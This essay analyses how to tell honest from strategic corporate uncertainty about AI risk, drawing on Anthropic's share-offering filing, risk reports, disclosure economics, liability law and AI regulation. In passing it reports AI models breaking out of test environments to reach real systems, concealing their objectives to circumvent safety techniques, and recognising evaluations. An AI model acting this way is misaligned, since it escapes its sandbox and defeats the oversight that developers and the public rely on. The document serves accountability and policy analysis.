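Tobacco companies told the public that the dangers of smoking were unproven and later told courts that everyone had always known about them. OpenAI has told one court that users had fair warning of ChatGPT's mistakes, and in another case has called a teenager's use of it unforeseeable. Outsiders can find such differences by comparing public documents from several places.

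Before Anthropic could sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to file a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports that risk warnings take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) puts the warnings at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

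The table pairs some of the warnings quoted or described in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Ortutay, Mills and Nolan, 2026) with what Anthropic or its chief executive had said elsewhere.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors in October 2026 | What it or Dario Amodei told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" | Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% |
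| Speed of progress | Models may improve faster than the company can develop safety measures | In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet |
| Measuring misalignment | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so the ability to measure their alignment "may decline" | The August Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes |
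| Break-ins during tests | Four cases of unauthorised access to real systems | Anthropic disclosed three cases in July and the fourth in September |

Anthropic's August report and its October warnings to investors largely agree. Anthropic called the risk "low" in the report and possibly existential in the warnings, but the two documents cover different things. The report assesses only the misalignment of present models, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The warnings also cover future systems and those of Anthropic's rivals.

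Where the accounts differ, investors arguably got the milder one. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice. The warning Ortutay quotes is about systems that might be "misused, replicated, weaponized" or allowed too much autonomy, but it does not specify who would allow this. Some employees have been blunter. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* described one Anthropic researcher who resigned, warning that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and another who put the odds of human extinction above 10%.

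A long, frightening list of risks in an IPO filing is little evidence that a company has secret knowledge or is unusually candid, because securities law requires companies to tell investors about the risks they face. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who observes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Shareholders may sue over a risk the company left out, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything they can think of.

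The law also determines whose risks the company describes. For example, Anthropic discusses a disaster caused by somebody else's AI as a risk to its own business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

Statements about what has already happened are more useful than warnings about what might happen. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at circumventing safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. That disclosure would make it hard for the company to claim in court later that nobody had imagined a model hiding what it was doing. According to the filing's cover, the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of the prospectus, but investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

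A company can avoid contradicting itself by having the same lawyers approve every document, or by putting the same vague warning in all of them. It may also have an honest reason for giving investors and customers different accounts, since investors ask what could reduce its profits and customers ask whether the product is safe.

### A cheap, informative test was not run

Outsiders can often run the missing test themselves. A journalist could ask the pharmacy's chatbot about well-known dangerous drug combinations and find out what the pharmacy would have learned. The journalist would have to ask the pharmacy's staff and check its records to find out whether it had already run the test or had decided against it.

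Anthropic missed an easy check in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and on 30 July it reported three break-ins. Staff found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's later assessment. That break-in dated from January, so the evidence had been in the company's records for at least six months. Mowshowitz took the delay as a reason to doubt Anthropic's assurance that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving.

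The innocent explanation is that Anthropic believed the partner-built test environment had no connection to the internet, and people seldom search for something they think is impossible. But somebody could have tried to open an outside website from inside the environment, which would have been even easier and would probably have exposed the mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames a failure of operational security. Carelessness fits the facts better than strategy, since a company that preferred not to know would be unlikely to go on to search 481 million transcripts.

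A second lapse was even harder to see from outside, because nobody could have discovered it by testing the public version of Claude. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

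A missing test is good evidence of what a company should have known, but much weaker evidence of whether the company was strategic or merely careless. Judging a company by a missing test is also prone to hindsight bias, because it has thousands of cheap tests to choose from and can't run them all. It is fairer to ask whether the test addressed a kind of failure that experts already knew about. The asbestos manufacturers in *Borel* had failed to test for a danger that experts already knew about.

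A company can also run many tests but avoid the one that might give a bad result. OpenAI failed to check its models' general accuracy about people. That may have been an oversight, but a company could leave the same kind of gap on purpose.

### The claim names nothing that would settle it

Asking a company what result would change its mind can help an outsider tell honest uncertainty from strategic uncertainty. Tobacco companies called for more research for decades, regardless of how much had already been done.

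Anthropic's Risk Report compares well. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong, so critics know what to challenge. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also concedes that if the first claim is false, many of the others fail too. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.

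The first claim is also hard to settle. A developer that tests for such abilities and finds none may have a safe model or one that conceals them well. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Sometimes no decisive test exists yet, so an honest company can show this signal just by saying so.

That explanation doesn't apply to questions about the rules a company has given its chatbot. Salvaggio calls keeping those rules secret "just a policy decision".

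A company risks nothing by naming a decisive test that nobody can perform for twenty years, such as a complete explanation of everything in the network. A promise is more credible if it includes a date and a commitment to publish the result either way.

### Records are lost or outside access refused

Outsiders can see a refusal of access immediately. They usually learn that a record is missing only after they ask for it, and it may take years to find out why. Tesla said it did not have crash data that was on its own servers, and Philip Morris executives violated a court order to preserve evidence. But companies also delete old data routinely, often to protect customers' privacy, and some have sound reasons to keep the details of their safeguards secret.

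A company can give reviewers enough access to appear open while keeping control of the result. METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the review of automated research in November, METR had much more data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing.

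A veto matters even when the company approves a review without changes, because readers may never hear of the reviews it blocked. The right to disclose redactions weakens this selection effect.

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can also uncover evidence before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic might not have found the fourth break-in when it did if staff had not been preparing transcripts for METR.

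### The proof demanded rises as evidence arrives

Scientists had reached a consensus on smoking and lung cancer by 1964, but tobacco companies kept saying that proof was missing. Spotting this signal requires dated records of what proof a company said would be enough.

AI developers often publish such standards as thresholds, levels of ability or risk that call for extra precautions. In August 2026 Anthropic updated its thresholds for models that automate AI research and models that help develop new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz observes that the company narrowed the biological threshold to whether a model could "substitute for the scarce human expertise", leaving out other ways a model might help. In November METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July.

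These facts are weak evidence that developers changed their rules to avoid being held to them. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI companies change their rules too readily, considers the new wording on research acceptable and the biological scenario a reasonable main concern. Developers also wrote their early thresholds before they had seen models this capable, so some of the wording was bound to need correcting.

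Anthropic raised its overall risk rating, against its own interest. By Mowshowitz's account, the company's argument supported a "very low" risk of misalignment, but it settled on "low" because it had become less certain. A company using uncertainty strategically would more likely have kept the lower rating and called the new evidence inconclusive.

Demanding better proof may be right, as it was in the Bendectin litigation. It is therefore more useful to check when a company raised its standard than whether it did, and whether it had already seen a result that would have met the old one. Mowshowitz thinks companies should honour a threshold even when the model that crosses it seems harmless, because a commitment is meant to settle the response in advance.

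A company can avoid showing this signal by making its first standard so vague that it never has to change it.

### Conduct does not match professed ignorance

DuPont told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company, but it moved women away from the chemical. OpenAI called Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT unforeseeable, though its own rules already prohibited using the product for self-harm. Outsiders can see a company's usage rules and which features it restricts, but its internal monitoring and private warnings usually become public later.

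Precautions are ambiguous evidence of what a company knows, because a responsible company also takes them when it is honestly unsure. People buy fire insurance without knowing that their house will burn down. A specific precaution is stronger evidence. DuPont's decision to move only women, for example, suggests that it was worried about pregnancy in particular. A general filter for dangerous requests suggests only that the developer knows people make them. Treating every precaution as an admission would also punish careful companies.

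A company's insurance can help show whether its uncertainty is honest. If the pharmacy gave its insurer an estimate of how often the chatbot makes mistakes, it can't tell an injured customer that no estimate was possible. But a company may lack insurance for innocent reasons. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

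Outsiders can easily misread a company's reasons for not releasing a model. In August 2026 Anthropic was using a model it called Model 2 "heavily" inside the company but had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, though an observer might infer that it had discovered something alarming. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors move faster. OpenAI's conduct that month was easier to interpret, because it was slowing the release of its Astra model and said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

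A company's actions can also fail to match its warnings. Anthropic warns that AI might endanger humanity while pursuing a business plan that, in Mowshowitz's summary, depends on AI that improves AI. The company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Its conduct could mean that it doesn't believe its own warnings, or that it expects others to build dangerous AI anyway and sincerely wants to get there first.

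Actions that cost a company money, such as delaying a profitable product, are the hardest signals to fake. By contrast, any company can announce that it monitors its models.

### When can outsiders see each signal?

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over relevant documents. Before then, outsiders can see at least part of most signals, but rarely the part that shows what the company knew.

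| Signal | What outsiders can see during a dispute | What may appear only after discovery | How easily a company can avoid showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private records contradict public statements | Leaks, or findings by reviewers with confidential access | Dated emails, memos and test results | Hard once the records exist |
| Doubt covers harms but not benefits | Advertising, public reports and interviews | Whether the company had measured both | Easy |
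| Audiences hear different accounts | Share-offering documents, court papers and sales material | Drafts, and the reasons for changing them | Fairly easy |
| A cheap test was not run | What the test costs and what it reveals now | Whether anyone proposed it, ran it or cancelled it | Fairly easy, by running weaker tests |
| The claim names nothing that would settle it | The claim and the answer to a direct question | Whether staff knew of a decisive test | Easy |
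| Records are lost or access refused | Refusals and the terms of any access | Deletion records and surviving copies | Fairly easy, by offering limited access |
| The proof demanded rises | Dated versions of published standards | Why and when the company changed them | Easy, by starting with a vague standard |
| Conduct does not match ignorance | Usage rules, product limits and delayed releases | Internal monitoring, warnings and insurance applications | Hard when honest conduct is expensive |

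The signals that are easiest to see early tend to be the easiest to avoid, so they become less useful over time. If strategic companies learned to hide a signal so well that only 30% of them showed it, compared with 20% of honest ones, finding it would raise the regulator's estimate of the probability that a company is strategic from 30% to 39%, instead of to 63%.

### Combining the signals

Suppose the regulator, now at 63%, finds a second signal with the same illustrative rates. If it is independent of the first, she multiplies the odds by four again:

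(120/70) × (80/20) = 480/70

That is a probability of 87%. Here "independent" means that honest companies that show the first signal are no more likely than other honest companies to show the second, and the same is true among strategic companies.

If the second signal merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 63%. Several news organisations reported Anthropic's warning about existential risk, but they were all quoting one filing, so the later articles added no evidence. Most real signals partly overlap. A company that refuses outside access will often also name no test that would settle the matter, because its lawyers have told everyone to say as little as possible. Suppose that, among companies that refuse access, 90% of the strategic ones and 60% of the honest ones also name no test. The second signal then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the regulator's probability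 from 63% to 72%.

The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the regulator could check properly for the original signal and did not find it, her 30% estimate would fall to about 10%. But if the signal lies in private files and she has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing it when it is there, finding nothing lowers her estimate only slightly, to 29%. A lack of damning memos before legal discovery is therefore almost no evidence of honesty.

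Checking many signals can mislead an accuser, because honest companies will show some of them by chance. If each of the eight signals appeared independently in 20% of honest companies, about half of those companies would show at least two. A critic who published only the two signals they found could claim an 87% probability that a company was being strategic. If the critic could have detected the other six had they been present, counting their absence would lower the probability to about 0.2%. The true figure would be less extreme, because real signals overlap and some are invisible from outside. But leaving out the absent signals would still be the same mistake as seeing only the propagandist's studies, so anyone who accuses a company based on these signals should also list the ones they looked for and did not find.

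## Why do companies stay silent, and why might they avoid finding out?

The regulator guessed that there was a 30% chance the pharmacy's plea of ignorance was strategic. Economists who study disclosure have worked out that such an estimate should depend most on how likely a company in that position is to have the facts. Silence can hurt a company as much as admitting the worst if everyone knows it has the facts, but is safer if the company may honestly not know. In that case, the company may decide that it is even safer not to find out.

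### When silence gives a company away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty.

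Suppose many companies sell chatbots whose safety is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Every company has tested its chatbot and can prove the result at no cost, and buyers know this and pay more for safety. If no company publishes its result, buyers assume the average, 0.5, so every company above 0.5 gains by publishing. The silent companies now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too, and the average falls to 0.125. After ten rounds, only companies below about 0.001 are still silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

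Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything that matters. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few results. The salesman then shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes none of the rest is better than the worst one shown. The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model would have been much harder to mislead if they had reasoned this way.

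Unravelling depends on conditions that often fail. Proof may be expensive, for example. If publishing a result costs a company the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale, a company at the borderline safety level *t* gets *t* − 0.1 by publishing and *t*/2, the average of the silent companies, by saying nothing. These are equal when *t* is 0.2, so the worst fifth of companies stay silent. Buyers may also be unable to understand the proof. Grossman points out that a doctor might have to give a patient years of medical training to explain a contribution to research on ulcers.

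Sometimes a claim about quality is hard to check, but anyone can see whether the product fails, as when a car breaks down. Grossman shows that a warranty can then replace proof. A seller with a good product can cheaply promise to pay for failures, so buyers grow suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. This assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the product. A pharmacy might trust its chatbot but still refuse to guarantee the advice, because customers forget to mention their other medicines.

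People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. Participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise, and the other participants were not sceptical enough when nothing was disclosed. A company with bad results may therefore gain by saying nothing, even when everyone knows it has results.

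### Hiding among companies that don't know

Milgrom's result also requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom suggested studying what happens when the buyer can't tell, but did not pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the closely related question of why managers often keep quiet about things such as earnings forecasts. Publishing them would not affect the company's future earnings, so the usual excuse of protecting trade secrets doesn't apply. Dye argues that managers can stay silent because outsiders can't be sure they have any information to publish.

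Suppose again that safety ranges evenly from 0 to 1, but that each company has evidence of how safe it is only with probability *p*. A company with evidence can publish it or claim to have none. It can't fake evidence, and a company without any can't prove that it has none.

Let *t* be the level of safety that buyers assume when a company is silent. A company with evidence publishes if its safety is above *t* and otherwise pleads ignorance. The silent companies are therefore a mixture. A fraction 1 − *p* of all companies know nothing, and their average safety is 1/2. A further fraction *pt* have bad news, and their average safety is *t*/2. If buyers judge silence correctly, *t* equals the average safety of the whole mixture:

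*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying both sides by twice the denominator and collecting terms gives

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

The quadratic formula gives one positive solution:

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

The table shows what this means for 1,000 companies.

| Chance that a company has evidence | Safety that buyers assume when it is silent | Silent companies that know nothing | Silent companies with bad news | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
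|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 500 | 207 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 100 | 216 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The regulator's guess of 30% would be about right if half of all companies had evidence. If she learned that nine in ten had it, she should start at 68%, before looking for signs that the pharmacy was acting strategically. How common it is for companies in an industry to have evidence therefore affects how much to infer from one company's silence.

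As more companies test, the number hiding bad news first rises, because more of them have something to hide. It peaks at 250, when three quarters of companies have evidence, and then falls. The benefit of hiding falls steadily throughout, since buyers think less and less of silent companies. When it is certain that every company has tested, *t* is zero and companies can no longer hide bad news by staying silent, at least if buyers are as alert as the model assumes.

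This suspicion hurts honest companies. A company that truly knows nothing has an average safety of 0.5, but buyers treat it as 0.41, 0.24 or 0.09. It can escape the suspicion by running a test if one is available, but not if it faces a genuine epistemic limit. Companies facing such limits suffer most where the limits are rarest.

### When is a test worth running?

In Dye's example, chance determines which companies have evidence, but a real company can decide whether to look for it. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) considers the decision to test together with the decision to disclose.

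Suppose that half of all companies have evidence, and that buyers pay $1 million for a perfectly safe chatbot and proportionately less for less safe ones. A silent company then earns about $414,000. If it secretly runs a test, it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. It has a 59% chance of getting a result worth publishing, which would earn it $707,000 on average. Otherwise it still earns $414,000. Its expected earnings rise to about $586,000, so it gains from any test that costs less than $172,000.

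Now suppose the law makes companies publish every result but lets them choose whether to test. Buyers can infer that a silent company has not tested, so they pay it $500,000. A company that tests will also earn $500,000 on average, minus the cost of the test. The rule therefore stops companies from hiding results but also removes their financial reason to test, unless the result would help them improve the product.

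*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) describes something similar in American chemical regulation. A manufacturer that reported a worrying study could expect the regulator to demand more tests or consider restrictions, while one that reported no known danger was likely to be left alone. A 1983 review found that only about 17% of manufacturers' mandatory product disclosures contained any information on long-term safety.

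More testing is not always better, though. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) notes that when testing and reporting cost money, a seller may do too much of them as well as too little. The company that made $172,000 from its secret test made nobody safer if it left the chatbot unchanged and customers kept using it as before. A test improves safety only when somebody uses the result to prevent harm, and liability can give a company a reason to do that.

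### How liability changes the decision

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates how this affects the company's behaviour with an example in which an accident costs $100,000. With no precautions, the probability of an accident is 15%. Moderate care costs $3,000 and lowers the probability to 10%, while high care costs $6,000 and lowers it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected harm is therefore $15,000 with no precautions, $13,000 with moderate care and $14,000 with high care, so moderate care is best for society. A company that has to pay for the harm faces the same totals, so it chooses moderate care.

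The example also shows what a test is worth. Suppose the company doesn't know how dangerous its product is, and an accident is equally likely to cost 200 or nothing. The average accident cost is still 100, so without a test moderate care is best, with a total cost of 13. A test would let the company choose high care if the product is dangerous, for a total of 22, and no care if it is harmless, for a total of 0. The average total would then be 11, so society gains from any test that costs less than 2. Whether the company would run such a test depends on the legal rule.

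| Legal rule | Company's expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test, before paying for it | Most it would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Negligence, if courts always expect moderate care | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Negligence, if courts expect the care that suits the actual danger | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Strict liability, if victims can prove their case only with the company's own test | 0 | 11 | Nothing, and it would pay up to 11 to avoid having the result |

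Ordinary strict liability gives a company the same reason to test its product as society has. If courts always expect moderate care, a company that takes moderate care is safe from lawsuits, so it has too little reason to find out whether its product needs more. If courts judge the company by a danger it didn't know about, it has to take high care when it hasn't tested, in case the danger exists. It would then pay up to 3 for a test that lets it stop taking high care, even though the test is worth only 2 to society. A court can also treat failing to test as careless in itself, as the *Borel* judges did when they applied constructive knowledge to asbestos manufacturers.

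These figures agree with more general results from 1992, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule. In another paper, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence encourages companies to gather too much information, because a company that meets the standard escapes all liability.

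Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurance can make ignorance attractive. In the example, a company that hasn't tested its product could take moderate care for 3 and insure itself for 10, for a guaranteed total of 13. If it tested first, its total cost would be 22 if the product was dangerous and 0 if it was harmless. That averages only 11, but a cautious company may prefer the certainty of 13. A large company with many products would probably mind the risk less.

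### Immunity for ignorance

The last row of the table describes the problem that concerns Wagner. Many toxic products cause latent harm, meaning disease that appears years or decades after exposure and could have several causes. Before an American court will consider whether the manufacturer was at fault, the victim needs scientific evidence that the product can cause the disease. Usually only the manufacturer is well placed to do the research. The victim will probably lose if the manufacturer does none, whereas any research it does may produce evidence against it. Wagner calls these effects "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge", and concludes that choosing ignorance is often rational.

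Wagner therefore thinks Shavell was too optimistic about strict liability and wrongly assumed that victims can get the evidence they need from sources other than the manufacturer. The objection is sound where it applies, as the table shows, because a company can't be made to pay for harm that nobody can trace to it. It also helps explain why Clarence Borel won, since his lawyers could use published research and didn't need the manufacturers' own tests.

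Wagner also separates two kinds of uncertainty that courts tend to blur. "Trans-scientific" uncertainty, a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, remains because nobody can perform the necessary experiment. For instance, researchers would need three million exposed animals and three million controls to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. "Preventable" uncertainty remains only because nobody has paid for ordinary tests. Courts make the victim bear the burden of both kinds, although the manufacturer could often have removed the preventable kind before selling the product.

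A lot of uncertainty about chemicals was preventable. According to Wagner, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. A 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found enough information for at least a partial assessment of the health hazards of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, both of which are subject to testing requirements, compared with about 10% of largely unregulated chemicals.

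The gap is good evidence that manufacturers could have learned much more than they did, but weaker evidence that they feared lawsuits, because a company also saves money by not testing, and customers seldom reward research into diseases that may appear in thirty years. Wagner blames markets and regulators as well as courts, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

A manufacturer that avoids research still has to worry about what others may discover. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies will also "invest in discrediting public research" that suggests they are causing harm. Deliberate ignorance can lead to manufactured doubt, since a company with no studies of its own has a strong reason to attack the few that exist. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) calls for liability rules that make corporations investigate what they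 have chosen not to know.

Ignorance protects a company much less when the harm is immediate and easy to trace. The pharmacy's customer went to hospital soon after taking two medicines together and may still have the chatbot's advice on their phone. The pharmacy would gain little by refusing to test, because the customer can prove what happened without the pharmacy's records.

### Does writing things down lose lawsuits?

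A company that learns of a danger still has to decide whether to put it in writing. Casper and colleagues quote a 2016 guide for businesses from the legal website FindLaw, which warns about an engineer who spots a possible design fault and emails a supervisor. The engineer means to help, but the email may later implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". Casper and colleagues remark on the guide's use of "when" rather than "if". They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about the Ford Pinto's fuel system, as an example of a company losing in court after its staff had discussed a risk in writing.

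They conclude that, unless the law requires documentation, AI developers have a "perverse incentive" to suppress written records of dangers. The incentive is real, but the guide gives general advice to businesses and the case is about a car, so neither shows that any AI developer has acted on such advice.

Whether keeping warnings out of writing benefits the company depends on how it responds to them. Suppose an engineer finds a fault that will lead to a lawsuit unless somebody fixes it. The lawsuit will cost $10 million, or $30 million if the other side finds an email proving that managers knew. If the engineer only mentions the fault in conversation, there is a 50% chance that somebody fixes it, so the expected cost is $5 million. If an email raises that chance to 80%, the expected cost is 20% of $30 million, or $6 million. Keeping the warning out of writing therefore saves the company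 an expected $1 million, but makes the fault two and a half times as likely to hurt someone.

But if emailed warnings led to a fix 90% of the time, the expected cost would be only $3 million, and the company would want the engineer to put the warning in writing. With these invented figures, the advice to avoid writing makes financial sense only for a company that fails to act on more than about one written warning in six.

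Public warnings raise the same problem. In October 2026 Axios described AI companies as unusually loud about their own dangers, and called candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation". An honest warning can later help prove that a company foresaw the harm, so Axios expected the companies' chief lawyers to push for fewer warnings.

Two columnists predict this, but other laws create the opposite incentive. For example, Anthropic had to warn investors at length before its share offering, and a lawyer who deleted those warnings to help with one kind of lawsuit would invite another. Companies could more easily cut back on what the law doesn't require, such as frank blog posts or interviews with engineers, and outsiders might never notice the omission.

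Candour can also help a defendant. Axios reports the argument that AI companies may escape the worst liability because they often spoke about the dangers and worked hard to protect users. OpenAI's warnings about ChatGPT's mistakes helped it win *Walters*. In the Raine case, OpenAI needed the saved chat history so that it could say ChatGPT had directed Adam to help more than 100 times. Records matter particularly for punitive damages. An email showing that managers knew of a danger hurts the company if they did nothing, but it may be the company's best evidence if the next email shows that they ordered a fix.

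Some American states go further and protect a manufacturer completely if its testing was "state of the art" and the danger was discovered only through later advances in science. Wagner considers this protection too unreliable to encourage much testing. The victim often chooses where to sue, and therefore whether the defence is available. New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed it in a drug case and refused to apply it in an asbestos case, within a few years of each other. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses the defence, and the victim's lawyers can use the company's test results against it.

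That is a strong reason not to test if the company's victims have no other evidence, but a much weaker one if they can prove the harm without the company's help. In that case, a company that never tested has no record of care to show the jury, and its opponents can point to the missing tests, as Borel's lawyers did.

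## Which disclosure rules work whether or not the uncertainty is honest?

Legislators seldom know which companies are honest, so they need disclosure rules that work on both honest and dishonest ones. One way to judge a rule is to imagine its effect on four developers whose models answer questions from pharmacies' customers.

The candid developer tested its model, found that it gave dangerous advice in 2% of conversations about risky drug combinations, and published the figure. The secretive developer got the same result and hid it. The incurious developer chose not to test its model. The diligent developer tested thoroughly and found very few errors, but could not establish whether its model makes as few errors when it isn't being tested. The secretive, incurious and diligent developers all reply "We can't be certain" when asked how often their models endanger customers.

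A good disclosure rule exposes secretive and incurious developers without punishing diligent ones. It also shouldn't leave candid developers worse off than secretive ones.

### Voluntary reports

If reporting is voluntary, the candid and diligent developers publish their evidence. The other two publish boilerplate such as "AI can make mistakes", which is true of every model. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell whether such a company has bad results or none. The candid developer may lose business, because a pharmacy that sees "2%" beside one product and a general warning beside another may choose the product with the general warning.

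The California Legislature decided in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that voluntary reports were not enough. It acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

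### A duty to disclose what is known

Under a duty to disclose known dangers, a developer that finds a danger and stays silent breaks the law. But a developer that hasn't looked for dangers has nothing to disclose, and the rule gives it another reason not to test, as Matthews and Postlewaite's analysis predicts.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly works this way. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

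The incurious developer can't skip testing entirely, because its framework has to describe how it looks for dangerous capabilities. But it writes the framework itself, so it can choose easy tests. It could also argue that a risk falls outside the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer that never investigated a danger might argue that the danger was not foreseeable.

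A developer can also comply while burying bad news. SB 53 lets developers put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, so one alarming figure could appear somewhere in hundreds of pages. Requiring a one-page summary in a standard format would make this harder.

New York State's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the more ambitious state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law.

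Neither SB 53 nor RAISE would require anyone to publish how often a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines. A chatbot that harms customers one at a time would probably never reach the threshold of 50 people harmed in a single incident.

### A duty to test and report

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, addresses companies that don't investigate their products' hazards. Since 2007, it has required companies that make or import at least one tonne of a chemical a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards, with more data required for larger quantities. The article containing the basic rule is headed "No data, no market". Ignorance therefore keeps a product off the market, rather than helping a company keep selling it as it did under the American rules that Wagner described.

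An equivalent rule for AI would stop the incurious developer from selling its model to pharmacies until it had run the required tests, and would make the secretive developer submit its results. The diligent developer could still sell its model, as long as the rule required specific tests and honest reporting but not certainty about everything else.

REACH also shows how a testing duty can fail. A company may skip a test by arguing that data on a similar chemical are good enough, which is sometimes only an excuse. The agency examines only some registrations closely, though in 2020 the EU raised the minimum share from 5% to 20% after earlier checks found data missing from many registrations. Standard tests can also miss dangers they weren't designed to detect. AI makes these problems worse because a model, unlike a chemical, can be changed by its developer every month and may detect that it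 is being tested.

Companies can also follow a procedure while ignoring what it reveals. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, despite formal compliance, in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

The closest AI equivalent to REACH is the EU's AI Act. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data, though the Act exempts some openly released models from some of these duties. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The incurious developer would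 break the law by not evaluating such a model, whatever it expected to find.

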